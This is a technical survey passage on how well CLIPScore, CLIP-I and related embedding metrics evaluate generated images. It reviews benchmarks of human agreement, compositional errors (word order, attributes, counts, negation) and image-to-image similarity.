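CLIPScore can order the images for each prompt well and still agree weakly with human ratings across prompts. Suppose prompts A and B each have one good and one bad image, and people rate the two good images equally and the two bad images equally. If CLIPScore gives both of A's images higher scores than both of B's, it can still rank the good image first for each prompt, but it will rank A's bad image above B's good one.

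| Image | Human rating | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, good | 5 | 0.34 |
| Prompt A, bad | 2 | 0.32 |
| Prompt B, good | 5 | 0.26 |
| Prompt B, bad | 2 | 0.24 |

Within each prompt, the good image scores higher than the bad one, which matches the human ratings. Pooling the images from both prompts gives four pairs in which people rated one image higher. The score orders three of these pairs correctly but puts A's bad image (0.32) above B's good image (0.26).

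The other statistics fall further. Pearson's correlation is 1 within each prompt but only 0.24 over all four images. Including the two pairs that people rated as ties, three of the six pairs are correct, so the tie-aware accuracy is 50%. Calibrating the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold wide enough to score those two pairs as ties also scores the correct pairs within each prompt as ties.

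Cosine scores depend partly on the prompt, because the text term in Sharma and Saxena's breakdown of the cosine cancels only when comparing images for the same prompt. A score can therefore do poorly on GenAI-Bench and reasonably well on T2IScoreScore without either test being wrong.

Deutsch and colleagues distinguish two ways to calculate a translation metric's agreement with human ratings. One pools all outputs, and the other calculates agreement separately for each source text and averages the results. For images, the second method groups by prompt and needs several rated images for each. A correlation is undefined when either the ratings or the metric's scores are all equal, so in practice evaluators drop such groups from the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can inflate a metric's result. When they rounded one metric's scores into a few wide buckets, its average correlation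 rose sharply because the scores in difficult groups became tied and those groups were dropped. Pairwise accuracy with ties avoids this problem because it is always defined.

A score used to compare two generators on the same prompts should agree with human ratings within each prompt. A fixed cut-off, such as rejecting every image below 0.25, requires agreement across prompts, and the GenAI-Bench result is a reason not to rely on CLIPScore for this.

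Differences between prompts don't fully explain CLIPScore's weakness. When Li and colleagues used it to pick the best of nine images for the same prompt, human ratings barely changed. Many errors in T2IScoreScore are missing objects, which contrastive training should make easy to detect, but nine images from one generator may all contain the right objects and differ only in details.

### Newer image generators

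GenAI-Bench, Kasaei and colleagues' test and T2IScoreScore all use generators from 2023 or earlier, which made cruder errors than current ones. These tests may therefore overstate how well CLIPScore works on today's images, whose errors are often harder to detect.

Souayed, Ebling and Gao (2025), in *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility*, used DALL-E 3 to illustrate simplified sentences for people with intellectual disabilities. GPT-4 turned each sentence into an image prompt, and four accessibility experts rated how well the images matched the text. The Pearson correlation between these ratings and CLIPScore was 0.13. It rose to 0.17 after the researchers adjusted for how strict each expert was.

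The experts' low agreement limited how high this correlation could be. Krippendorff's alpha for the match ratings was 0.38 on the images that all four had rated and 0.12 on the larger set that at least two had rated. As a rough rule, a score can't correlate with a single rating more strongly than the square root of the rating's reliability, which here is between 0.34 and 0.62. The experts also completed only 976 of the 2,600 planned annotations, and some sentences were hard to illustrate, such as one about the capitalisation of the programming language Fortran. The result is weak evidence about CLIPScore in general, but it shows that the score couldn't replace the experts. *Exposing Blindspots*, which covers images of different cultures, reports a higher correlation of 0.42 with human quality ratings.

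Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026) tested CLIP on an easier task, matching images to the right text, in *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards*. They had Gemini 3 Pro illustrate 75 reports of serious injuries to US road workers, then used CLIP's ViT-L/14 to compare each report with 300 images, four of which illustrated it. The average cosine was 0.243 for matching pairs and 0.178 for mismatched ones. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a random matching pair scores higher than a random mismatched pair about 85% of the time. One of the right images ranked first for 46.7% of reports, compared with 1.3% by chance.

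Three construction professionals and three civil engineering students rated the images. For images generated in one step, they judged that the hazard matched the report in only 62.3% of ratings. Hazard errors also mattered most, since the reviewers marked the hazard as wrong in 93.7% of the ratings where they rejected an image as teaching material.

Neece and colleagues don't report the correlation between cosines and ratings, so the study can't show how often CLIP gave a high score to an image of the wrong hazard. The researchers also generated four-step sequences that led up to each accident, and scored the final image. When each type was ranked separately, CLIP ranked the right image first for 30.7% of reports with the sequences and 49.3% with the one-step images. Yet the reviewers' average ratings for the match with the report were about the same, at 3.94 for the sequences and 4.07 for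 the one-step images out of 5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in realism was larger, at 3.51 for the sequences and 4.14 for the one-step images. The comparison suggests that CLIP scores and ratings measure different things, so a lower CLIP score may not reflect a worse match.

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, covers 16 generators, including GPT-Image-2, Nano-banana-2, Seedream-4.5 and FLUX.2-dev. For each of 2,000 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, human experts compared two images from different generators and chose the one that fitted the prompt better, or declared a tie. They judged aesthetic quality separately.

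The embedding score in this test came from FG-CLIP 2, a newer CLIP-style model, rather than CLIPScore. The first column, pair AUC, shows how well the score difference predicts which image won, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It excludes pairs that were tied according to either the experts or the measure. The second column is the share of correct choices among pairs that were not tied according to the measure. The third compares the measure's ranking of the 16 generators with the human ranking.

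| Measure | Pair AUC | Correct when it picked a winner | Spearman over 16 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG-CLIP 2 | 0.63 | 58% | 0.58 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 65% | 0.87 |
| Checklist of questions | 0.73 | 66% | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned judge model | 0.75 | 71% | 0.91 |

The last two are the benchmark's own measures, and its creators trained the judge model on expert reviews, so the comparison between FG-CLIP 2 and VQAScore is more neutral. VQAScore's lead here supports the GenAI-Bench result, and it comes from a different research group, using newer images and comparisons within prompts. On average, FG-CLIP 2 placed a generator 2.8 positions away from its human rank, compared with 1.9 for VQAScore. These rankings are uncertain because there are only 16 generators, but VQAScore also leads in the pairwise results.

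Preference models may also become less reliable over time. ImageReward was among the strongest measures in Kasaei and colleagues' test, but in this test its pair AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. The two tests measured different things, since this one compared ImageReward with judgements of aesthetic quality, but the result is a reason to recheck any measure on images from the generators it will score.

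The paper offers only examples for CLIPScore itself. In one kind of failure, a generator swaps the colours of two subjects, and the image still gets a high CLIPScore because everything named in the prompt is present.

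## Testing for errors of word order, attributes, counts and negation

"The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same words in a different order. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues found that BLIP picked the second caption for a photograph of a grazing horse, with a probability of 81%. A bag of words is a text reduced to its words, without their order. A score that treats captions this way can't detect composition errors, such as an image with the right objects in swapped roles.

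### Why training gives little reason to learn word order

Contrastive training teaches a model to match images to captions within a batch. Ignoring word order raises the loss only if the batch also contains a caption with the same words in a different order, which is rare with web captions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in COCO and in Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, and had models search for the image that belonged to each shuffled caption. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. Performance also dropped little when the researchers cut each image into nine squares and shuffled those. A model can therefore do well at CLIP's training task without using word order or image layout.

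NegCLIP is a CLIP model fine-tuned with deliberately wrong captions in each batch to make it more sensitive to word order. For example, the caption "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is ..." is paired with a false version that swaps the two animals.

### Winoground and EqBen

In *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) collected 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and the reverse, with the cart in the tree. A model scores all four combinations of photograph and caption, and three statistics give the share of examples it gets right:

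- **Text score:** each photograph has a higher score with its own caption than with the other caption.
- **Image score:** each caption has a higher score with its own photograph than with the other photograph.
- **Group score:** both conditions hold.

Guessing passes the text and image scores 25% of the time each, because each requires two correct comparisons. To pass the group score, the two correct combinations must rank above the two incorrect ones. There are six equally likely ways to fill the top two places, so guessing passes 16.7% of the time.

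EqBen uses the same format, and some of its image pairs are synthetic scenes with controlled differences. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* reported these percentages for both tests in 2024:

| Score | Winoground text | Winoground image | Winoground group | EqBen text | EqBen image | EqBen group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
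| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 43.3 | 21.3 | 17.5 | 48.6 | 43.6 | 35.0 |
| VQAScore (best version) | 60.0 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 59.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | – | – | – |

Winoground's image score measures how well a model picks the image that matches a caption, which is the ability needed to compare two generated images for one prompt. CLIP scored only 11.5% on it.

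A result below chance looks as if CLIP favours the wrong pairing, but it can also come from fixed leanings. Take these invented cosines:

| | "the tree is in the shopping cart" | "the shopping cart is in the tree" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a tree in a cart | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Photograph of a cart in a tree | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The first caption has the higher cosine with both photographs, and the first photograph has the higher cosine with both captions, so the example fails on all three scores. But the correct pairs add up to 0.56 and the wrong pairs to 0.55, so the cosines contain some information about the correct pairing. Comparing the two sums cancels the effect of one caption or photograph having higher cosines overall. Guessing would get this comparison right half the time.

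*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) reports such biases on What's Up, a test with photographs of two objects in different positions. CLIP's ViT-B/32 picked the correct caption for 90.7% of the photographs where one object was to the left of the other, but only 11.2% of those where it was to the right. It gave "left of" the higher score nearly every time, and its group score on these pairs was zero.

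Winoground measures more than word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of its examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds that a model may fail because the relevant object is small or out of focus.

### ARO, SugarCrepe and answers that need no image

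The ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues has more than 50,000 cases. Most consist of a photograph, a correct caption and the same caption with two objects or two attributes swapped, so guessing scores 50%. CLIP scored 63% on relations and 62% on attributes. BLIP scored 88% on attributes, but only 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs such as "eating". Another part of ARO mixes a COCO caption with four scrambled versions of it, so guessing scores 20%. CLIP scored 46% on this part.

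Some wrong captions, such as "the grass is eating the horse", can be rejected without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the captions from ARO and two similar tests with a model that rates plausibility and a grammar checker, neither of which receives the image. On nine of ten tasks, at least one of the two matched or beat the best of 17 CLIP models. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model relates the words to the picture, though a low score still counts against the model because it missed an answer that can be found from the wording alone.

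The flaw also inflated the measured gains from training on wrong captions. On swapped-word captions from the older methods, NegCLIP, which was trained on wrong captions, scored 94%, and a CLIP fine-tuned without them scored 69%. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, they scored 75% and 71%.

SugarCrepe has 7,512 cases based on COCO. Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent false captions by replacing, swapping or adding an object, attribute or relation. They then balanced the set so that the plausibility model and the grammar checker did no better than guessing. CLIP's ViT-B/32 picked the right caption 91% of the time when the false one named a different object, but only 64% of the time when it swapped two attributes and 61% when it swapped two objects. People scored 99% or 100% on all three kinds of false caption.

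Models can still often pick SugarCrepe's correct caption from the text alone. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model and tested it on SugarCrepe without the images. It averaged 82.4%, against 72.9% for CLIP. One clue is length, because a caption with something added is longer and a language model usually gives it a lower probability. Llama 2, a text-only model, picked the right caption in more than 90% of those cases. Udandarao and colleagues recommend tests that match several captions to several images at once, as Winoground does.

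SugarCrepe++ makes the task harder by giving each image two correct captions in different words, both of which must score higher than the false one. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) treats it as more trustworthy than SugarCrepe. But both tests use COCO, as do many of the models trained to do better on them, which may inflate those models' scores.

### How newer encoders do

Delisle and Perona compared 22 encoders on older tests and on their own test, CompoSET, which has 1,776 pairs of generated images. Each pair shows the same busy scene with a single edit, such as a red tin changed to blue. On average, 8% of the pixels differ between the two images, compared with about 97% in Winoground. CompoSET uses Winoground's scoring, so random guessing scores 16.7% on both tests, compared with 50% on SugarCrepe.

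| Encoder | Winoground group | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | CompoSET group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (2021) | 7.5 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 4.4 |
| MetaCLIP 2 H/14 (2025) | 11.0 | 80.2 | 69.3 | 8.9 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M/14 (2025) | 15.2 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 13.9 |

SigLIP 2 is clearly better than the original CLIP, but even its CompoSET score, the highest of all 22 encoders, was only 13.9%. The comparison has no results for ARO or EqBen. However, CompoSET tests the same thing as ARO's attribute cases by swapping colour or material between two objects, and it has a matching image for each caption.

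The encoders did far worse on colour swaps than on simple colour changes. When an edit gave one object a new colour, their group scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%. When it exchanged the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders scored 5.8% or less. Delisle and Perona conclude that the encoders systematically favour the wrong assignment. Another possible explanation is that the encoders have fixed leanings towards particular captions. This is especially plausible here because the images are so alike (their average cosine under CLIP is 0.986) that a slight leaning can outweigh the effect of the edit. Under either explanation, the cosine can't be used to tell which object has which colour.

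DreamLIP was the exception, scoring 18.6% on colour swaps. Its developers trained it on detailed machine-written captions, split into shorter ones that each had to match the image. This fits the conclusion of *Long Story Short* (2025) that skill with long captions and skill with composition reinforce each other. DreamLIP's score also held steady as CompoSET's captions grew longer, while most encoders lost two or three points.

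Some general multimodal models do better. On 200 of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5% when prompted to choose between two options, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12% and 13%.

### Counting

CLIPScore correlated least with human ratings on prompts about counting, and CLIP also did poorly when tested directly on counting. On the Winoground examples that involve counting, such as "three white and two brown eggs", CLIP's ViT-L/14 had a group score of 7.8% in 2024, compared with 54.9% for VQAScore.

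VALSE tests whether a model can tell correct captions from altered ones, and three of its tasks involve counting. Udandarao and colleagues report that CLIP scored 57.5%, 62.1% and 62.5% on these tasks, where guessing scores 50%. On the task where CLIP scored 57.5%, Llama 2 scored 68.0% without the images, so here too a model can get some of the answers from the wording alone.

Newer encoders still have this problem. On CompoSET, changes in number and added or removed objects were among the edits that the 22 encoders handled worst.

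### Negation

SugarCrepe leaves out negation because the word "no" would reveal which caption is false. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using negation in both correct and incorrect captions. Its test, NegBench, has 79,000 examples, including some in which the model chooses the best of four descriptions of an image. On photographs from VOC2007, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer stated what was present, as in "this image includes a dog", and 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

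If the cosine depends on the nouns in a caption and hardly at all on "not", a false caption can score higher than a true one. For a photograph of a dog, the false caption "this image does not include a dog" would get a higher cosine than the true caption "this image does not include a cat", because it names the dog. In the same way, a generated street full of cars can outscore an empty one for the prompt "a street with no cars".

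Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP models with 86 million to 632 million parameters, as well as SigLIP and AIMV2, and none of the larger or newer models beat the baseline. Fine-tuning on millions of captions with negation raised multiple-choice accuracy by 28% according to the paper's abstract and by 40% according to its introduction. *HANCLIP* (2026) still describes many modern models as near chance on NegBench. With its method, SmartCLIP, a CLIP variant, ranked the right image first for 46.29% of negated captions, up from 43.75%.

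### What the separate embeddings contain

In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) show that CLIP's embeddings do record which attribute belongs to which object, at least for simple scenes, although these failures suggest otherwise. They used CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn pictures of coloured shapes. Yet when CLIP had to choose between "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" by cosine similarity, it was right 58% of the time, close to guessing.

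They then tested image and text embeddings separately. For each shape, they trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, to predict that shape's colour. The test scenes used combinations of colour and shape that were not in the training data. The classifiers chose the correct colour out of eight 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% of the time from text embeddings.

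Embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so a classifier might find a pattern even in a bag of words. To check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to record only which attributes were present. Classifiers did worse on those embeddings than on CLIP's, at 66% for images and 85% for text. Accuracy on CLIP's image embeddings fell from about 90% for scenes with two objects to about 60% for scenes with many.

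The information is lost when the cosine compares the two embeddings. The cosine multiplies them position by position and adds up the results, so if the image encoder records "the cube is red" in one direction and the text encoder records it in another, the match adds little to the score. In CLEVR, the weights that read colours from images and the weights that read them from text had a cosine similarity of only 0.20.

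The correction, LABCLIP, multiplies the text embedding by a matrix A before the comparison:

score = x · (A y)

where x is the image embedding and y the text embedding. A has a weight for every combination of a position in x and a position in y, so the first number of the image embedding can now be compared with the seventh of the text embedding. CLIP itself stays frozen. For ViT-B/32, A has 512 × 512, or about 262,000, weights. It starts as the matrix that changes nothing, and training adjusts it with CLIP's contrastive loss plus captions whose attributes have been swapped.

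The table shows how often each model ranked the right caption above the false one. Koishigarina and colleagues trained A on CLEVR for the CLEVR test, and on either COCO or the web-image dataset CC3M for the other tests.

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP, trained on COCO | LABCLIP, trained on CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, swapped colours | 58% | 95% (trained on CLEVR) | – |
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 68% |
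| ARO, relations | 63% | 82% | 78% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 74% | 68% |

The CLEVR result is the most convincing, because a blue cube is as plausible as a red one and the wording alone doesn't reveal the right caption. Gains on ARO are harder to interpret. The matrix A changes only the text embedding, and training on shuffled captions could teach it to lower the score of odd sentences whatever the image. On SugarCrepe's swaps, half the gain disappeared when the training data didn't come from COCO, the source of the test. LABCLIP was also slightly worse than CLIP at classifying pictures of single objects. The study concerns attributes, so it doesn't show that counts or negation can be recovered in the same way.

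### Diagrams without their arrows

Arrows convey much of a diagram's meaning, so diagrams are a hard test for a score that responds mostly to what is present. In *DiagramEval*, Liang and You (2025) had three language models draw diagrams for 361 computer-vision papers, and used SigLIP to score the results against the original diagram and against a description of its layout. Removing every connection from a diagram lowered the score, but also changing the layout from vertical to horizontal raised it part of the way back, though Liang and You don't report by how much. An irrelevant change in appearance can therefore partly hide the loss of all the relations.

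One generated diagram contained every label in the description but no clear flow between them, and it received a text score of 1. It scored 0 on Liang and You's own measure, which extracts the boxes and arrows and checks whether the arrows connect the same boxes as in the original.

Two researchers also judged whether 50 of the generated diagrams expressed the same logic as the originals. The correlation with their ratings was 0.11 for the text score and 0.08 for the image score, compared with 0.43 for matching boxes and 0.41 for matching connections. The exact values are uncertain with so few diagrams, and the language model that extracts the arrows sometimes makes mistakes.

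### A swap test to run

Published results cover other people's encoders and prompts. A reader can test a particular scorer in an afternoon by changing the prompts and rescoring the same images.

1. Choose about 200 images that a person has confirmed match their prompts. If an image is already wrong, the altered prompt may be the true one.
2. Write a false version of each prompt with a single change, keeping the length and plausibility as similar as possible.
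3. Score each image with both prompts, using the same checkpoint and preprocessing as in the real evaluation.
4. For each kind of change, count how often the false prompt scores higher, with ties as half.

| Change | True prompt | False prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Swap attributes | a red cup beside a blue plate | a blue cup beside a red plate |
| Swap roles | a dog chasing a boy | a boy chasing a dog |
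| Recount | three boats on a lake | four boats on a lake |
| Negate | a street with no cars | a street with cars |

If a score is useless for detecting an error, the false prompt will score higher than the true one about half the time. With 200 images for one kind of change, the standard error of this rate is about 3.5 percentage points, so 46% is indistinguishable from guessing and 30% is clearly better. With 50 images, the standard error is about 7 points.

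Some prompts score higher with almost any image, which can be checked by scoring both prompts against unrelated images. If the false prompt wins 30% of the time with the right images and 30% with unrelated ones, the scorer is responding to the text alone. For swaps, a stricter check is to find or generate an image that matches the false prompt, score all four image-prompt pairs, and see whether the two correct pairs have a higher total than the two wrong ones.

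Suppose the false prompt scores higher than the correct one 8% of the time when it names a different object, but 48% of the time when it swaps colours. The scorer can then help find images with missing objects, but a higher average score for one generator is not evidence that it puts colours on the right objects more often.

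## Comparing a generated image with a real one

Some tasks require comparing a generated image with a real image instead of a prompt. A generator that has learned someone's dog from a few photographs should draw that dog, not a similar one. An editing tool asked to change the sky should leave the house alone, and a codec, which compresses and restores images, should return the picture it received. These tasks are commonly scored by the cosine similarity of two image embeddings. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses of this score, including in methods that teach a generator a new subject and in a video generator whose developers compared each frame with the next to measure consistency.

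### Three formulas

CLIP-I is the cosine similarity of two images' embeddings under CLIP's image encoder E:

CLIP-I(x, x′) = cos(E(x), E(x′))

DINO similarity uses the same formula with embeddings from DINO, an image encoder trained without captions. When there are several photographs of a subject, evaluators usually average the scores over every pair of generated image and photograph. Some papers use other names for these scores, such as *ML-CLIPSim* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which calls the cosine similarity of two image embeddings "CLIPScore" although no text is involved.

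CLIP-I values are much higher than image-text cosines because all images lie on the same side of the modality gap. The average CLIP-I is about 0.48 for two COCO photographs and 0.94 for two chest X-rays, by the estimate in "Reading the number". A CLIP-I of 0.80 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same kind of image.

Directional similarity is meant for edits. It needs the source image x, the edited image x′, a text t that describes the source and a text t′ that describes the intended result. With T as the text encoder,

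directional similarity = cos(E(x′) − E(x), T(t′) − T(t))

For example, suppose an edit moves the image embedding from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to (0.8, 0, 0.6), while the text embedding moves from (−0.8, 0.6, 0) to (−0.8, 0.48, 0.36). The changes are (0, −0.6, 0.6) and (0, −0.12, 0.36), and the cosine between them is 0.89. The images and texts are far apart in the first coordinate, but it cancels in both subtractions, so a gap of this kind doesn't affect the score.

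### The unchanged copy

If an editing tool returns its input unchanged, the CLIP-I and DINO similarities between input and output are exactly 1, so a tool that ignores every instruction scores higher on these metrics than any tool that follows them. The same flaw gives high scores to a generator that reproduces a training photograph regardless of the prompt, and to a video that repeats a single frame.

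Averaging over several photographs reduces the advantage of copying one of them but doesn't remove it. Suppose four photographs of a dog have cosines of 0.80 with one another. A copy of one of them scores (1 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.85, while a new, genuine photograph of the dog would score about 0.80. The average similarity between the real photographs is a useful baseline, because a generator that scores well above it may be copying.

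Directional similarity handles exact copies better. For a copy, the difference between the two image embeddings is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and code that adds a small constant to the denominator returns 0. But cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so if an edit moves the image embedding only 1% of the way along the line in the example above, the score is still 0.89, even though the edit might be too small to notice. The score also doesn't measure how much of the rest of the picture stayed the same.

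| Measure | What it compares | Score of an unchanged copy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-I, DINO similarity | edited image and source | 1, the best possible |
| Directional similarity | change in the image and change in the text | undefined, or 0 in some code |
| CLIPScore with the target text | edited image and intended result | same as the source image |

An evaluation of edits needs at least one measure of what stayed the same and one of what changed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Asymmetry and Trajectory Binding in Noise-Anchored Diffusion Inversion*, show how the two can conflict. They study inversion, which finds noise from which a generator can rebuild a photograph, so that the photograph can be edited. Their method stores the noise and blends it into the generator's predictions. Blending across the whole picture preserved the background best, but it also affected the area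 to be edited and weakened the match with the target text. Blending only outside that area improved the background's PSNR (pixel error on a logarithmic scale) by about 5.1 decibels over no blending, and lowered similarity to the target text by only about 0.01.

Park and colleagues treat CLIP-I as a secondary check because it measures "global semantic identity", while a reconstruction has to match one particular image. Their main measures are pixel error, PSNR, SSIM (which compares local structure) and LPIPS (which compares neural network features). Pixel measures can also be misleading. In some of their tests with a larger generator, storing a cruder summary of the noise smoothed the picture, which raised PSNR but made LPIPS worse.

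### What damage does to the score

Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, used CLIP ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input to measure how far embeddings move when paintings are damaged. To reduce the resolution, Asperti shrank each image and enlarged it again. The table gives the average cosine similarity to the undamaged image.

| Change | AI-generated paintings | Human paintings |
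|---|---|---|
| Saved again as PNG | 1 | 1 |
| Shrunk to 168 × 168 pixels | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Converted to greyscale | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random crop, 40% of the shorter side | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Shrunk to 48 × 48 pixels | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The embeddings stay close through moderate damage but not severe damage. At 112 × 112 pixels an image keeps a ninth of the encoder's normal input, yet the cosine is still about 0.86. At 24 × 24 pixels the cosine for human paintings is 0.56, not far above the 0.48 estimated for two unrelated COCO photographs. Asperti gives no figure for two unrelated paintings, which could well be more alike than two unrelated photographs, so 0.56 may be no better than a random match.

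The result for re-saved images follows from the definition because PNG keeps every pixel, so it doesn't show that CLIP-I ignores the artefacts of lossy formats such as JPEG. CLIP-I also misses more in large images than the test shows. A 1,024-pixel reconstruction that has lost all detail finer than the encoder's input size should score close to 1, because the encoder's preprocessing discards that detail from both images.

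The size of the drop is also a poor guide to how much the content has changed. Greyscale conversion leaves every object in place and lowers the similarity by 0.10, while CompoSET's pairs, which differ by a single edit, have an average cosine of 0.986. The comparison is rough because the images and encoders differ, but a reconstruction that gives one object the wrong colour could easily score higher than a correct one in slightly different tones.

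Asperti also found that changes people barely notice can move an image's embedding a long way. An optimiser adjusted four generated paintings to shift their embeddings along the main direction that separates AI-generated from human paintings, changing no pixel by more than 5% of the full range. The embeddings moved by 0.21 to 0.47 in the two dimensions Asperti plotted. For embeddings of length 1, a distance of 0.47 means a cosine of at most 1 − 0.47²/2 ≈ 0.89 between the original and adjusted images, about the same as converting the picture to greyscale gives. Ordinary editing tools don't search for such changes, but a system trained to raise CLIP-I could find them.

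### Agreement with human quality ratings

Ding and colleagues tested CLIP-I on TID2013 and LIVE, two older collections of distorted photographs that people had rated for quality. The figures are Spearman correlations with those ratings.

| Measure | TID2013 | LIVE |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.687 | 0.873 |
| LPIPS | 0.670 | 0.924 |
| CLIP-I | 0.744 | 0.892 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.786 | 0.951 |
| DISTS | 0.830 | 0.948 |

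CLIP-I scores match human judgments fairly well, but MS-SSIM and DISTS did better on both collections. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM from 2003 that uses no neural network, and DISTS compares structure and texture in a neural network's features. On LIVE, CLIP-I did only slightly better than plain pixel error.

CLIP-I was more competitive when judged against the behaviour of other models. Ding and colleagues made 66 damaged versions of each of 2,000 photographs and paired versions with nearly equal PSNR. In each pair, the better version was the one that changed the predictions of a majority of seven vision models less. CLIP-I picked that version 80.3% of the time, LPIPS 80.4%, DISTS 76.9% and PSNR 62.0%. Their own measure, which also compares the embeddings of individual patches at several layers, reached 82.8%. They argue that damage to a small area can spoil a detector's output while barely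 changing the embedding of the whole image.

The best measure therefore depends on who or what will use the restored image. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, reach the same conclusion for systems that transmit a picture's meaning instead of its exact pixels. They find that no single measure covers reconstruction, preserved meaning and success at a later task.

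Both collections contain damaged copies of one photograph, so they don't test whether CLIP-I ranks two new pictures of the same dog the way its owner would. An evaluator can check this by showing people a reference photograph and two generated images, asking which image is closer to the photograph, and counting how often the one they choose has the higher CLIP-I score.

### Whether CLIP's image-to-image similarities can be trusted

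CLIP's loss compares images only with texts. Mistretta and colleagues argue that the similarities between images are therefore uncalibrated, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment. If two photographs each have a cosine of 0.30 with "a photo of a dog", each is about 72.5 degrees from the caption. The photographs can then be up to 145 degrees apart, so their cosine with each other can be anywhere from −0.82 to 1.

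To show the effect, they took 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs and removed the few that CLIP's ViT-B/32 ranked wrongly against the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". They then used each dog photograph as a query and ranked all the others by CLIP-I. The mean average precision (mAP) was 83.1%. It would have been 100%, with every dog ranked above every cat, if the similarities between images were as good as those with text.

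They also found a partial remedy, which is to convert the query image into a text-like embedding. An optimiser adjusts an invented word in the phrase "a photo of …" until the phrase's embedding is as close as possible to the image's, and the search then uses the phrase instead of the image. Over 15 datasets this raised average mAP by 2 to 3 points, from 39.2 to 41.2 for ViT-B/32. The conversion helps only when it replaces an image-image comparison with an image-text one. In matching images to class names, which already compares images with text, it lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy from 61.9% to 56.4%. It made almost no difference for SLIP, whose training also compares images with images.

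Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute both the geometry and the experiments. Their geometric point is that an image has a cosine with many texts, not just one. In two dimensions, let the caption be (1, 0) and the images (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both images have a cosine of 0.8 with the caption, but only 0.28 with each other. A second caption at (0, 1) has cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 with them, and the two captions together fix each image's position. In d dimensions, d captions are enough. If the rows of X_T are caption embeddings, the rows of X_I are image embeddings and S holds the cosines between them, then

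S = X_T X_Iᵀ, so X_Iᵀ = X_T⁻¹ S

and the similarities between images, X_I X_Iᵀ, follow.

The algebra holds if no caption embedding is a weighted sum of the others, which is stricter than Herzog and Wang's condition that all the captions differ. It shows that the similarities between images aren't arbitrary, but not that they are accurate, because small errors in the image-text cosines can cause larger errors in the image embeddings. For example, if the second caption is (0.995, 0.1), almost the same as the first, an error of 0.01 in its cosine with an image shifts the image's second coordinate by 0.1. Caption embeddings crowd together (the cone effect), so image-text cosines that are accurate enough for matching could still imply inaccurate image-image cosines.

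Their experimental reply is stronger. They repeated the cats-and-dogs test with DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone and so can't lack an image-image objective. The last two rows give the accuracy of classifying photographs given one or sixteen labelled examples of each animal.

| Test | CLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | DINOv3 ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image mAP | 99.3 | – | – |
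| Image-to-image mAP | 87.1 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Accuracy with one example | 84.2 | 76.2 | 80.2 |
| Accuracy with sixteen examples | 99.7 | 97.3 | 97.8 |

CLIP had the best result in every row. Herzog and Wang conclude that the task is ambiguous, because a photograph of a dog on a sofa is also a photograph of a sofa, so a cat on a sofa is a reasonable match. With sixteen examples, it is clear that the animal matters, and the errors nearly disappear. They also found that SigLIP, trained only on image-text pairs, and SigLIP 2, which adds an image-image objective, have almost identical similarity distributions.

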